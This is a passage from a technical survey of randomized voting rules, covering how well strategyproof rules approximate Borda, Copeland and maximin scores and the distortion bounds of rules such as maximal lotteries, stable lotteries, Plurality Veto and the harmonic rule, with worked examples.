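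If no single row averages more than r against some lottery over the columns, then no mixture of rows does either, because a mixture's average is a weighted average of the rows' averages. A rule that averages at most r over several profiles must score r or less on at least one of them, so r is a ceiling on the ratio of every strategyproof rule. To prove the ceiling, it is enough to find a hard lottery over profiles and check the unilateral and duple rules one at a time. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that the hardest lottery gives a ceiling equal to the best ratio that any mixture of rows can reach.

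Procaccia's lottery for Borda has m − 1 voters and hides one strong option, x, chosen at random. Each voter independently places x in a random position among the top √m. The voters rank the other options in rotation, so that each of those options takes every place in the order once. Option x then scores at least (m − 1)(m − √m), nearly the maximum, and every other option scores at most m(m − 1)/2, about half the maximum.

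A unilateral rule uses only one ballot, on which x is equally likely to be any of the top √m options, so it elects x with probability at most 1/√m. A duple rule chooses between two options, and x is one of them with probability at most 2/m. Under both kinds of rule, the winner is nearly always an option with about half the best score, so no strategyproof rule can guarantee a fraction of the best score larger than 1/2 plus a term of order 1/√m. With 100 options, x scores at least 8,910 and the others at most 4,950, so the limit is 0.1 + 0.9 × 4,950/8,910 = 0.60. With 10,000 options, it is 0.51.

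### Copeland and maximin

Under Procaccia's definition of the Copeland score, an option gets one point for each two-way contest it wins and a fixed fraction of a point for each tie. If a tie is worth half a point, the random-pair rule elects options in proportion to these scores, so the calculation for Borda also applies and gives the same guarantee of m/(2(m − 1)).

The proof of the limit uses an election in which a few voters among many decide every contest. One voter casts each of the m! possible rankings, which ties every contest, and m − 1 further voters break the ties. These tie-breakers all put the same option x first and rank the others in rotation, so x wins all m − 1 of its contests and each other option wins (m − 2)/2. Because there are so many voters, one can choose the tie-breakers and x so that the rule elects x with probability at most 4/m. The rule's winner then usually has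 slightly less than half the best score.

Maximin is much harder to imitate. Procaccia reuses the Borda lottery but lets each voter place x anywhere in the top half. At least m/2 voters then prefer x to any given rival, so its maximin score is at least m/2. Every other option scores 1, because the rotation always puts some rival above it for all but one voter. No unilateral or duple rule finds x with probability above 2/m, so the ratio is at most 6/m. An option's maximin score depends on its worst pairwise contest, and a randomly drawn pair is rarely that contest.

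The last column works out the bounds for 100 options, with a tie worth half a point under Copeland.

| Score | Guarantee of the best rule given | Ceiling for every strategyproof rule | With 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | order 1/√m (random ballot) | order 1/√m | 0.18 to 0.30 |
| Borda | 1/2 + order 1/m (Borda-proportional) | 1/2 + order 1/√m | 0.505 to 0.60 |
| Copeland | 1/2 + order 1/m (random pair) | 1/2 + order 1/m | 0.505 to 0.515 |
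| Maximin | none | order 1/m | 0 to 0.06 |

### What the ratio measures

A ratio of one half for Borda sounds respectable next to 0.18 for plurality. In the seven-voter election, where a, b and c have Borda scores of 6, 10 and 5, the strategyproof rules do better still:

| Rule | Expected Borda score of the winner | Fraction of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform draw | 7 | 0.70 |
| Random ballot | 53/7 ≈ 7.57 | 0.76 |
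| Borda-proportional | 161/21 ≈ 7.67 | 0.77 |
| Random pair | 25/3 ≈ 8.33 | 0.83 |

In the example, the uniform draw gets 70% of the best score without using the ballots. The average Borda score is always half of the highest possible one, so a uniform draw guarantees at least half of the best score under Borda, and by the same reasoning under Copeland. With 100 options, using the ballots raises the guarantee from 0.5 to 0.505.

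Random ballot can even do much worse than the uniform draw. Suppose ten voters, each with a different favourite, rank 1,001 options. They all put the same compromise second and the other nine voters' favourites at the bottom. The compromise has a Borda score of 9,990, while the ten favourites average 1,036. Random ballot always elects one of the favourites, so on average it gets about 0.10 of the best score, compared with 0.50 for the uniform draw.

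The ratio also depends on how a rule counts points. Veto gives an option a point for every ballot that doesn't rank it last. With 100 options, the average option collects 99% of the possible points, so picking one uniformly at random has a ratio of at least 0.99. Procaccia suspects that veto looks easy to approximate only because of this scoring. The natural aim is to minimise the number of last places, but the best option may have none, and then no ratio makes sense.

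The Copeland result depends on the scoring in the same way. If an option's score is its wins minus its losses, as in the standard definition, Copeland elects the same winner, but the scores always add up to zero, so the uniform draw has an expected score of zero. Suppose there is a Condorcet winner and the other options each win half of their contests against one another. Random pair then has an expected score of 1, while the best score is m − 1. With 100 options, subtracting losses cuts random pair's fraction of the best score from 0.505 to about 0.01, although the ballots and the winning probabilities are the same.

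One remedy is to compare scores by subtracting instead of dividing, since adding the same amount to every option's score doesn't change the differences between them. Mennle and Seuken (2015), in *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms*, measure the largest gap, over all profiles, between the share of voters the best option satisfies and the share the rule satisfies on average. For three voters and three options, they prove that random ballot has the smallest gap of any strategyproof rule if the aim is to maximise first places. Its worst case is the two-to-one split from the previous section, where majority rule satisfies 2/3 of the voters and random ballot averages 5/9, a gap of 1/9. If the aim is to avoid last places, random pair is best, with a gap of 2/9, while random ballot has a gap of 4/9. So the best strategyproof rule again depends on which standard rule one wants to imitate.

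Procaccia also argues that the gain over a uniform draw may matter when there are few options. With three options, the Borda-proportional rule guarantees at least 0.73 of the best Borda score, compared with 0.50 for the uniform draw. He adds that his rules have sensible properties that the ratio doesn't measure. Random pair never elects an option that loses all its contests, and under both rules a voter can sometimes raise an option's chances by moving it up the ballot, which is impossible under a uniform draw.

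He also found one score, Bucklin, for which a strategyproof rule beats the uniform draw by a margin that doesn't vanish as options are added. With m options, an option's Bucklin score is m − j, where j is the smallest number such that more than half of the voters rank the option in their top j. A uniform draw has a ratio of 1/4 for this score, and a rule that Procaccia calls surprising has a ratio of at least 13/48, which is only about two percentage points higher. He concedes that it is "difficult to argue" that these results answer the question in his title with a yes, but leaves open that other scores might allow good approximations.

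### Counting changed ballots instead of points

*Strategyproof Approximations of Distance Rationalizable Voting Rules* (Service and Adams, 2012) replaces the score with a distance between elections. Some elections have an obvious winner, for example because every voter ranks the same option first. In any other election, a rule can elect the option that would become the obvious winner with the least change to the ballots.

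Several standard rules fit this description. Plurality elects the option that needs the fewest changed ballots to become everybody's first choice. Borda elects the option that needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring options to become everybody's first choice, since an option loses one point and needs one swap for each place it sits below the top of a ballot. In the seven-voter election, a needs 8 swaps, b needs 4 and c needs 9. The approximation ratio is now the expected distance of the elected option divided by the smallest distance, so it is at least 1 and lower is better.

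On this measure random ballot imitates plurality well. Suppose the plurality winner has x of the n first places, with x below n, and therefore needs n − x changed ballots. Random ballot elects it with probability x/n. Otherwise it elects an option that at least one voter ranks first, and which therefore needs at most n − 1 changes. The ratio is at most

x/n + ((n − x)/n) × (n − 1)/(n − x) = x/n + (n − 1)/n,

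which is never more than 2 − 2/n. Service and Adams show, with Yao's principle, that no strategyproof rule can guarantee less. The ratio of a uniform draw, by contrast, grows in proportion to the number of voters.

For Borda, the new measure reverses Procaccia's ranking of the rules. Suppose 99 of 100 voters rank 100 options in the same order and the last voter swaps the top two. The best option then needs one swap to become everyone's first choice. Random ballot elects it 99% of the time and otherwise elects the runner-up, which needs 99 swaps, so its winner needs 1.98 swaps on average. The Borda-proportional rule spreads its probability down the whole ranking, and its winner needs about 3,267 swaps on average. That winner still averages 67% of the best Borda score, because an option in the middle of every ballot collects many points.

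Service and Adams prove that random ballot's ratio for Borda is at most m(1 − 1/n), while that of the Borda-proportional rule is of order nm, no better than a uniform draw. Random ballot still does badly when there is a compromise. In the example with ten voters and 1,001 options, the compromise needs 10 swaps and the favourites 8,964 on average, a ratio of 896 against an upper bound of about 901. But no strategyproof rule can achieve a ratio of lower order than m. Any rule that keeps a fixed probability of using a duple part, or of electing something other than the drawn voter's first choice, has a ratio of the same order as a uniform draw's as the numbers of voters and options grow, because in nearly unanimous elections it will sometimes miss the winner that almost everyone agrees on.

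The results depend heavily on what counts as an obvious winner. Plurality elects the option that needs the fewest changed ballots to become the first choice of every voter, and that option also needs the fewest to become the first choice of a majority. Suppose exactly half of the n voters rank w first and the rest spread their first places evenly over many options. Then w is one ballot short of a majority, while each of the others needs nearly n/2 more. A strategyproof rule can't reliably find w, so on average its winner needs on the order of n times as many changes as w, which is as bad as picking an option uniformly at random. If the target is unanimity, then on the same ballots w needs n/2 changes and the others nearly n, so a wrong winner is at most about twice as far away as w.

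Service and Adams get the same order n when the target is a Condorcet winner and the distance is the number of ballots changed, swaps made, or voters added (which gives the maximin rule). They leave out elections that already have a majority or Condorcet winner, because no strategyproof rule always elects that winner and the ratio would then be infinite. They also settle the question about veto, where the aim is to elect an option with few last places. No strategyproof rule beats the order n/m, which a uniform draw achieves.

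### Weakening the guarantee against lying

Later work gets much closer to the standard rules by forbidding fewer lies. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (Brandt and Lederer, 2024) uses the weaker kind of strategyproofness mentioned earlier, which forbids only lies that benefit the voter under every set of utilities that fits their ranking.

This allows rules that elect each option with probability proportional to the k-th power of its plurality or Copeland score. Increasing k widens the relative gaps between scores, so the rule gets arbitrarily close to the original. In the plurality example with 1,100 voters, the expected score is 0.18 of the best score with k = 1, 0.59 with k = 2 and 0.94 with k = 3.

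The proof that no lie helps under all utilities that fit your ranking has three cases, depending on how the lie changes the total of the powered scores. A lie can't raise your favourite's score or lower your last choice's. If the total rises, your favourite's chance of winning therefore falls. If the total falls, your last choice's chance rises. If the total stays the same, the highest option on your true ranking whose score changes becomes less likely to win. In each case, the lie hurts you under some of those utilities.

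The seventh voter, who ranks c,b,a, illustrates how much protection is left. With squared plurality scores, her honest ballot gives a and b a chance of 9/19 each and c 1/19. If she puts b first, the chances become 9/25 for a, 16/25 for b and zero for c. She loses her small chance of c, but her chance of ending up with a drops from 47% to 36%. If she values c at 1 and a at 0, she gains by lying whenever she values b above 25/79, or about 0.32. With tenth powers the threshold falls to about 0.00002, so she gains by lying unless she dislikes b almost exactly as much as a. The rule is then very close to plurality, and she has practically the same reason to lie as under plurality itself.

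## How much does randomization help when voters are honest but only rank the options?

This section assumes that every voter submits their true ranking. The group can still make a poor choice, because a ranking shows that a voter prefers football to ballet but not by how much. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced a measure of this loss, called distortion, in 2006. Distortion is the largest factor by which a rule that uses only rankings can fall short of the best result for the group, across all possible sets of ballots and all strengths of preference consistent with them. A rule with distortion 1 would always choose the best option.

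Researchers define the best result in two ways. In the utility model, each voter has a utility of zero or more for every option, and the best option has the highest total. Rankings can't show whether one voter cares a million times more than the others, so researchers usually put voters on a common scale by assuming that each voter's utilities add up to 1. Distortion is the highest total utility divided by the expected total utility of the rule's winner.

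In the metric model, which Elliot Anshelevich, Onkar Bhardwaj and John Postl proposed in 2015, voters and options are points in a space, such as houses and possible sites for a school, or positions on a political map. Voters prefer closer options, so they rank them from nearest to farthest. The organisers don't know the distances, only that they obey the triangle inequality, which means that going directly from x to y is never longer than going through z. Distortion is the expected total distance from the voters to the winner, divided by the lowest total distance for any option.

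### Why a coin helps when votes split evenly

Suppose there are two options, a and b, two miles apart. Voter 1 prefers a and voter 2 prefers b. A voter who lives exactly halfway is equally far from both and could rank them either way, so these two arrangements both fit the ballots:

| Voter 1 lives | Voter 2 lives | Total cost of a | Total cost of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| at a | halfway | 0 + 1 = 1 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
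| halfway | at b | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

A deterministic rule must pick one option, and either choice has three times the optimal cost in one of the arrangements. A fair coin has an expected cost of 2 in both, twice the optimum. A biased coin does worse in one of them. If a wins with probability p, the expected cost in the lower row is 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p, which is more than 2 whenever p is above one half. Similarly, a bias towards b makes the expected cost in the upper row more than 2.

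### Utilities that add up to one

The seven-voter election, with three ballots a,b,c, three b,c,a and one c,b,a, shows the same effect in the utility model. Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026) proved in *Computational Aspects of Distortion* that the worst utilities for any lottery are ones where each voter values their top few options equally and the rest at zero, so there are few cases to check.

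Suppose a rule elects the Condorcet winner, b. In the worst case, the three voters who rank a first care only about a, the three who rank b first value all options at 1/3, and the seventh voter cares only about c. Then a has a total utility of 4 and b has 1, so the distortion is 4. Electing a or c for certain gives an even higher distortion. Random ballot has a distortion of at most 1.75 in this election. Ebadian and colleagues also give a linear program that finds the lottery with the lowest distortion for any profile. Here that lottery elects a, b and c with probabilities of about 40%, 45% and 15%, and its distortion is about 1.71.

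The benefit of randomization grows quickly with the number of options. Suppose there are 100 options and 99 equally large groups of voters, each with a different favourite, and everyone ranks the remaining option, z, second. If a deterministic rule elects z, every voter may care only about their favourite, so z is worth nothing to anyone. If it elects one group's favourite, that group's members may value all 100 options at 1/100 each, while everyone else values their favourite and z at 1/2 each. Option z is then worth about 4,900 times as much in total as the winner.

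With m options, this loss is at least of order m² for every deterministic rule, and plurality does no worse than that. The plurality winner is ranked first on at least 1/m of the ballots, and a first choice is worth at least 1/m to the voter, so the winner has at least 1/m² of the highest possible total.

Randomized rules can do far better, but Craig Boutilier and five co-authors showed in 2015 that any randomized rule must have a distortion of at least √m/2, where m is the number of options. With 100 options, that lower bound is 5.

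1. Split 100 voters into ten groups of ten. Each group ranks a different option first, which gives ten favourites.
2. Whatever lottery the rule returns, at least one of the ten favourites, x, wins with probability 1/10 or less.
3. Suppose the ten voters who put x first care only about x, and the other ninety value every option at 1/100. Then x has a total utility of 10.9 and every other option has 0.9.
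4. The winner's expected total is at most 0.1 × 10.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.9, so the distortion is at least 5.7.

The rule fails because the rankings don't show which of the ten groups cares. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022), in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, obtained a limit of the same order for voters who approve or disapprove of each option. In their construction, every voter has a different favourite, and the option worth finding is one group's shared second choice.

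### Stable lotteries

Ebadian and colleagues also found the first rule that reaches the order √m. They looked for a way to represent as many voters as possible, because a rule that gives little weight to a large group's favourites can cause a heavy loss if that group turns out to care strongly.

The idea comes from research on electing committees. A committee of k options is stable if, for every option outside it, fewer than 1/k of the voters prefer that option to every member. Some elections have no stable committee, but there is always a stable lottery, which draws the committee at random so that, for every option x, the expected share of voters who prefer x to every member is below 1/k.

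The proof again uses von Neumann's minimax theorem. By the theorem, it is enough to find a good reply to each lottery a challenger might use to pick x. The reply is to draw the k committee members from that same lottery. Then x is one of k + 1 options drawn in the same way, so a voter likes it best with probability at most 1/(k + 1).

With probability 1/2, the voting rule draws a committee from the stable lottery with k = √m and elects one of the committee's members at random. Otherwise, it elects one of the m options at random.

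The best option, x, has total utility W. A voter who doesn't prefer x to the whole committee likes some member at least as much as x. Each voter who does prefer x to the whole committee reduces the bound by at most 1, because no utility exceeds 1. With n voters, there are at most n/√m of these on average, so the members' utilities add up to at least W − n/√m on average. A random member therefore has expected total utility of at least W/√m − n/m. The uniform draw on tails has expected total utility n/m, because each voter's utilities add up to 1. Each side of the coin comes up half the time, so the n/m terms cancel, the expected total is at least W/(2√m), and the distortion is at most 2√m.

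With 100 options, the lowest possible distortion is therefore between 5.7 and 20 for randomized rules and between 4,900 and 10,000 for deterministic rules.

These bounds grow with the number of options because almost any pattern of utilities is possible. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, assume instead that each option has d measurable features and that a voter's utility is a weighted sum of them. They had in mind cases such as choosing among an AI system's possible answers, which are too numerous to list. If the organisers know the features, a version of the stable-lottery rule has a distortion of order √d, however many options there are. Deterministic rules have a distortion of at least order d².

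### Distance as cost

Distances are much more constrained than utilities, so we can infer more about them from rankings. The two-voter election shows that no deterministic rule can have distortion below 3. Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah proved in 2020 that a deterministic rule can achieve 3 for any number of options.

They look for an option c that allows a particular matching of voters. Each voter v gets a partner u, each voter is the partner of exactly one voter, and v likes c at least as much as u's first choice, t. If x is the best option, then c is no farther from v than t is, and the triangle inequality gives

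d(v, c) ≤ d(v, t) ≤ d(v, x) + d(x, t) ≤ d(v, x) + 2d(u, x).

The last step holds because u is at least as close to t as to x. Summed over all voters, the distance to c is at most three times the distance to x. The hard part was proving that every election has such an option.

A later rule, Plurality Veto, finds one easily. Each option starts with one point for each voter who ranks it first. Voters then take turns removing a point from their lowest-ranked option that still has any, and the option that loses the last remaining point wins. In the seven-voter election, a, b and c start with 3, 3 and 1 points. The three a,b,c voters remove c's point and two of b's, the three b,c,a voters remove all of a's, and the seventh voter removes b's last point, so b wins.

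Random ballot has a distortion of 3 − 2/n with n voters, barely better than 3 in a large electorate. Suppose a and b are again two miles apart, 99 voters live at a, and one lives halfway between a and b and ranks b first. The voters' total distance is 1 mile to a and 199 miles to b. Random ballot elects b one time in a hundred, so the expected total distance is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 199 = 2.98 miles.

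Some researchers conjectured that a better randomized rule would reach 2, the value for the two-voter election. Moses Charikar and Prasanna Ramakrishnan disproved this in 2022 with elections in which every lottery has a distortion of at least about 2.1126. Researchers already knew that two broad classes of rules cannot beat 3, those that use only the share of voters on each side of every two-way contest and those that always elect some voter's first choice.

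### Maximal lotteries and RaDiUS

*Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) gave the first rule whose distortion is below 3 by a fixed amount. The rule mixes two others, neither of which does this alone.

Maximal lotteries date from the 1960s and are defined by a game in which two players each name an option and a randomly drawn voter decides which of the two wins. A maximal lottery is an equilibrium strategy for this game, meaning a way of randomizing that no option beats more than half the time. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always elects it.

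Otherwise the maximal lottery spreads its probability. Suppose four voters rank a,b,c, three rank b,c,a and two rank c,a,b. Then a beats b by 6 to 3, b beats c by 7 to 2, and c beats a by 5 to 4. In a cycle of three, each option's chance is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margin is 5 between b and c, 1 between a and c, and 3 between a and b, so a, b and c get chances of 5/9, 1/9 and 3/9. Against an option drawn from this lottery, a, for example, wins by 3 votes one time in nine (when b is drawn) and loses by 1 vote three times in nine (when c is drawn), so its average margin is zero.

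The other rule, RaDiUS, stands for "random dictatorship on the uncovered set". It works like this:

1. Choose a threshold β between one half and 1, such as 70%.
2. Say that y covers z if at least a β share of voters prefers y to z, and every option that beats y by such a margin also beats z by such a margin.
3. Remove every option that another option covers.
4. Draw a voter at random and elect their favourite among the options that remain.

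In the seven-voter election with β at 70%, b covers c, because six of the seven voters prefer b to c and no option beats b. Nothing covers a, because it loses only by 4 to 3. So a wins with probability 3/7 and b with probability 4/7. With β at 55%, b also covers a and always wins. With β close to 100%, the rule becomes random ballot.

Maximal lotteries and RaDiUS do badly in different elections. Charikar and colleagues show that a maximal lottery can choose options whose total distance from the voters is, on average, close to three times the minimum only if nearly half the voters are clustered almost exactly where the best option is. In that case, if far more than half of all voters prefer y to z, at least one voter in the cluster does too, so y is hardly farther from the best option than z is. RaDiUS uses such large majorities to remove options and does well in exactly these elections. The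 combined rule uses a maximal lottery about 55% of the time and otherwise uses RaDiUS with a randomly chosen threshold. Its distortion is at most 2.753.

### The bounds since 2026

That figure stood for more than three years, until *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem* (Frank, 2026) lowered it to 2.5 by pairing the maximal lottery with a simpler rule called Integrated Veto. This rule is a continuous version of Plurality Veto. All voters remove points at the same time from the lowest option on their ballot that still has any, and each option's chance of winning is proportional to its average score over the process. In the seven-voter election, this gives a, b and c chances of 32%, 63% and 5%. A fair coin then decides between this lottery and a maximal one.

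Jia and Peng (2026) explain why the mixture works in *Robust Lottery Compression for Metric Voting*. Let x be the best option. For any group of options containing x, let q be the share of voters who rank some option outside the group above x. Those voters must be some distance from x, so q gives a lower bound on the average distance from voters to x. Let ℓ be the probability that a random voter ranks the whole group above the drawn winner, which measures how much worse than x the winner can be. If ℓ is at most λq for every such group, the distortion is at most 1 + 2λ.

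Under Integrated Veto, ℓ is at most q², which is a strong bound when q is small. Under a maximal lottery, ℓ is at most the smaller of q and 1/2, which is a better bound when q is large. The average of the two bounds is never more than ¾q, which gives 1 + 2 × ¾ = 2.5.

Ye independently found the same rule and showed in *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion* (2026) that no other weighting of the two parts does better, even if the weights can depend on the ballots.

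The next improvements came from dropping the mixing and returning to stable lotteries, this time to elect one option. In the game behind maximal lotteries, one player now draws two options from their lottery instead of one. The challenger still names one option, and a random voter picks their favourite of the three. In equilibrium, the challenger wins at most a third of the time. The voting rule elects one option drawn from the first player's lottery. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) proved in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* that this rule has a distortion of 7/3, or about 2.33.

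The number of draws can also be random. In *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, Shah (2026) uses 1, 2, 9 or 10 draws, with suitable probabilities, and proves that the distortion is at most 2.1441. He also shows that no other choice of probabilities could get below 2.136.

Cai, Frank and colleagues went further by changing the formula. If a voter prefers the challenger to a share r of the lottery, that voter prefers the challenger to all k draws with probability rᵏ. They replace rᵏ with other increasing functions of r, and one of these gives 2.1248, the best bound so far. That is only 0.012 above 2.1126, the lower bound for any rule. No function would bring this family of rules below 2.1232, so closing the gap will take either another kind of rule or a higher lower bound. Shah obtained his proofs from GPT-5.6 Sol under his guidance and checked them, and the main ideas of the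 2.1248 analysis came from GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

How low a randomized rule can go depends on how much of the ballots it uses. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026) collects the known values:

| Information the rule uses | Best distortion of a randomized rule |
|---|---|
| Which option wins each two-way contest | 4 |
| The share of voters on each side of each contest | 3 |
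| How voters rank each set of three options, in total | 7/3 |
| Full rankings | between 2.1126 and 2.1248 |

Organisers can therefore get most of the improvement over 3 even if they know only how the electorate as a whole ranks each set of three options.

### What a single draw can cost

All of these figures for randomized rules are averages over the random draw. A group that elects a leader once gets only one winner, who may be worse than the average. Charikar and colleagues note that people traditionally avoid lotteries in important matters because bad luck could be disastrous.

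Some of the rules above do carry this danger. In the election with 99 voters at a, Integrated Veto elects b about once in ten thousand draws. This adds only 0.02 to the expected cost, but when b wins, the group's cost is 199 times the optimum. The stable-lottery rule for the utility model picks an option at random half of the time, so it can choose one that almost nobody wants. Its designers point out that a much smaller fraction than half would also work, but with higher distortion.

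Maximal lotteries are safer because they limit how bad an unlucky draw can be. Cai, Gao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* that every option a maximal lottery can elect has a distortion of at most 4 + √17, or about 8.12. This bound is still well above the 3 that Plurality Veto guarantees every time.

They also asked how much randomness a rule needs. Under their rule, the organisers use the ballots to make a list of options, possibly with repeats, then publish it and draw one entry with equal chances. They proved that a list of some fixed length brings the distortion below 3, however many voters and options there are. Jia and Peng showed that 164 entries are enough.

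A short list also limits how bad a possible winner can be. Every entry on a list of 164 has at least a 1 in 164 chance of winning, so an option 199 times as bad as the optimum would add about 1.2 times the optimum to the average. Before making the list, Jia and Peng therefore remove the options that Integrated Veto eliminates early. With 802 entries, they guarantee an average of at most 2.78 times the optimum, and no entry is more than about 8.1 times as bad as the optimum. With 10,000 entries, the guaranteed average falls to 2.61 times, but the limit for a single entry rises to about 12 times.

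Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, proved that every election has a lottery over two options, with possibly unequal chances, whose distortion is below 3. The general improvement is extremely small, since one would have to take the logarithm of its reciprocal more than 4,000 times in a row to bring it down to 1. The improvement is larger when one option is popular. If half the voters rank an option first, electing it with probability 2/3 and a suitable second option otherwise gives distortion 7/3. No rule that randomizes over only two options can guarantee less than 7/3 in every election. It is not known whether a fair coin flip between two options can always achieve distortion below 3.

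A short list answers part of the objection. Voters can read it before the draw and check that the organisers followed the rule, and a disastrous option can't go unnoticed because its probability is tiny. But a short list can't guarantee that a single draw is as good as the average. In the two-voter election, if the coin picks a, the ballots still allow a to have three times the cost of b. The same problem arises under any rule, so a guarantee below 3 can only hold on average. A group that decides only once and can't risk a bad draw is better off with Plurality Veto, whose winner never has more than three times the optimal cost, than with a list that averages 2.78 times the optimum but may reach 8 times.

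If the group can share out the result, it can keep the total cost below three times the optimum without a random draw. A list of 164 entries can also fill a committee of 164 seats, with some options holding several, and that committee meets the bound. Cai, Gao and colleagues compare their list to the two consuls of ancient Rome, who took turns leading month by month.

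## How much of that gain survives when voters can lie?

The guarantees for honest voters don't cover false ballots, and the rules with the lowest distortion give some voters a reason to lie. This follows from the random dictatorship theorem, which shows that with three or more options, every ex post efficient rule other than a random dictatorship can be manipulated.

Maximal lotteries are ex post efficient. Suppose every voter prefers x to y, but the lottery gives y some chance of winning. In equilibrium, any option the lottery can elect breaks even against it. But x does at least as well as y against every third option and beats y unanimously, so x would do better than break even, which an equilibrium doesn't allow. A maximal lottery also always elects a Condorcet winner when one exists, so it isn't a random dictatorship.

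In the nine-voter election from the previous section, four voters rank a,b,c, three rank b,c,a and two rank c,a,b. The maximal lottery gives a, b and c chances of 5/9, 1/9 and 3/9. If one of the b,c,a voters reports c,b,a instead, b's margin over c shrinks from 5 to 3, while the other two margins stay at 3 and 1. The chances become 3/7, 1/7 and 3/7. Although she moved her favourite, b, down her ballot, its chance rises from 11% to 14%, and the chance of her last choice, a, falls from 56% to 43%, so she gains whatever her utilities are. The lie works because a's chance in a cycle depends on the margin between b and c, which she can cut. Maximal lotteries therefore fail even the weaker kind of strategyproofness that Brandt and Lederer use.

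To rule out such lies, we have to use Gibbard's mixtures of unilateral and duple rules, so we need to know how low their distortion can be.

### Utilities that add up to 1

The harmonic rule, which Craig Boutilier and his co-authors proposed in 2015, is strategyproof and comes close to the best rule for honest voters if each voter's utilities add up to 1. The organisers toss a fair coin. On heads, they draw one of the m options uniformly at random. On tails, each option gets 1 point for every ballot that ranks it first, 1/2 for every second place, 1/3 for every third place and so on, and it wins with probability proportional to its points. Both halves are point-voting rules, so no voter gains by lying.

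Let x be the best option, with total utility W among n voters, and let H be the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is roughly the natural logarithm of m.

1. A voter who ranks x in position j values it at no more than 1/j, because the j − 1 options above it are worth at least as much and the total is 1. So x has at least W points out of nH.
2. The points therefore elect x with probability at least W/(2nH), which contributes at least W²/(2nH) to the winner's expected total.
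3. The uniform draw contributes n/(2m), since the average option has total utility n/m.
4. Divided by W, the two contributions add up to at least 1/√(mH), whatever W is. The distortion is at most √(mH).

With 100 options, the harmonic rule's distortion bound is 22.8. The stable-lottery rule, which voters can manipulate by lying, guarantees 20. According to Ebadian and colleagues, Bhaskar and colleagues proved in 2018 that no strategyproof rule has distortion of lower order than √(m log m), so the harmonic rule is the best possible strategyproof rule up to a constant factor. The logarithm arises because the rule has to cover every ballot position where a strong option might appear. If each position j had a chance of 1/j, the chances would add up to H, which is more than 1, so the rule has to scale them down.

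Random ballot does far worse in this model. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) gives its distortion as order m^(3/2), which for large m is worse than ignoring the ballots, since a uniform draw never loses more than a factor of m. An election with 10,000 options shows how this happens:

- 98% of the voters spread their first places evenly over 3,333 options. Each of them values their favourite and the same 3,333 "filler" options equally, and nothing else.
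- The other 2% spread their first places evenly over another 3,333 options. Each of them values their favourite and the remaining option, x, at 1/2.

Option x has a total utility of 1% of n, but random ballot never elects it because nobody ranks it first. Random ballot nearly always elects an option from the first group. Only about one voter in 3,400 gives that option any utility, and those voters give it just 1/3,334. Random ballot's distortion here is about 68,000, while the harmonic rule guarantees a distortion of at most 313.

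With few options the order can reverse, and random ballot can beat the harmonic rule. In the seven-voter election, the harmonic rule gives a, b and c chances of 33.5%, 36.2% and 30.3%. Suppose the three b,c,a voters care only about b, and each of the other four values only their top two options, equally. Then b has total utility 5, a has 1.5 and c has 0.5. The harmonic rule's winner is worth 2.46 on average and random ballot's 2.86, so the harmonic rule's distortion is at least 2.03, while random ballot's is 1.75. Ebadian and colleagues (2026) compute the exact distortion of point-voting rules for up to five options, and also find that choosing by the exact figures leads to different rules than choosing by the general formulas.

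### Utilities from 0 to 1

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, use a different common scale, on which every voter values their favourite at 1, their last choice at 0, and the options between at any values that fit their ranking. Range voting asks voters for these numbers and elects the option with the highest total, which gives voters a reason to exaggerate. They measure how large a fraction of that highest total a strategyproof rule can guarantee. This fraction is the inverse of distortion, so higher is better.

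The simplest rules preserve very little of the gain. Suppose the voters split into 99 equal groups with different favourites, and all of them value a shared second choice at nearly 1. Random ballot then elects an option with about 1/99 of the best total, which is no better in order of magnitude than picking an option uniformly at random. The random-pair rule is worse still. Suppose three popular options are each the favourite of a third of the voters, and every voter ranks the other two at the bottom. Each popular option loses to every unpopular one by two to one, so a popular option wins only if both options drawn are popular. With 100 options, this happens 0.06% of the time, and otherwise the winner is worth almost nothing to anyone.

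Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen found a rule that does better. With probability 3/4 it picks an option uniformly at random, and with probability 1/4 it picks a random voter and then one of that voter's top √m options at random. It achieves at least 0.37 × m^(−3/4) of the best total.

*Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes* (Lee, 2019) raised the order to m^(−2/3) by drawing from each voter's top m^(1/3) options instead. The version that Ebadian and colleagues describe tosses a fair coin to choose between this step and a uniform draw. To see why it works, we can treat each voter as either liking an option or not, because in the worst case for rules of this kind, all utilities are close to 0 or 1. Let k = m^(1/3), and let s be the share of voters who like the best option, x.

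- Suppose at least half of x's supporters like more than k options. Then the utilities of all the options add up to at least snk/2. The uniform draw alone secures k/(4m) of x's total, which is m^(−2/3)/4.
- Otherwise at least half of x's supporters rank it in their top k, and the rule elects x with probability at least s/(4k). The uniform draw also secures 1/(2ms) of x's total, because every voter likes at least one option. The first figure is good when s is large and the second when s is small, and the larger of the two is never below 0.35 × m^(−2/3).

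With 1,000 options, the rule guarantees at least 1/400 of the best total, compared with 1/1,000 for the uniform draw alone. The uniform draw is essential, because the version in Lee's paper, which mixes in random ballot instead, can fall to order m^(−5/6). This happens when most voters each like only one option and x's few supporters like a separate set of options. Random ballot then nearly always elects something that only a few voters like.

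No strategyproof rule based on rankings can beat the order m^(−2/3). Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen prove this with an election that hides a good option, x, just below the top of a few ballots. With 1,001 options, it looks like this:

1. One thousand voters each like a different option and rank x last.
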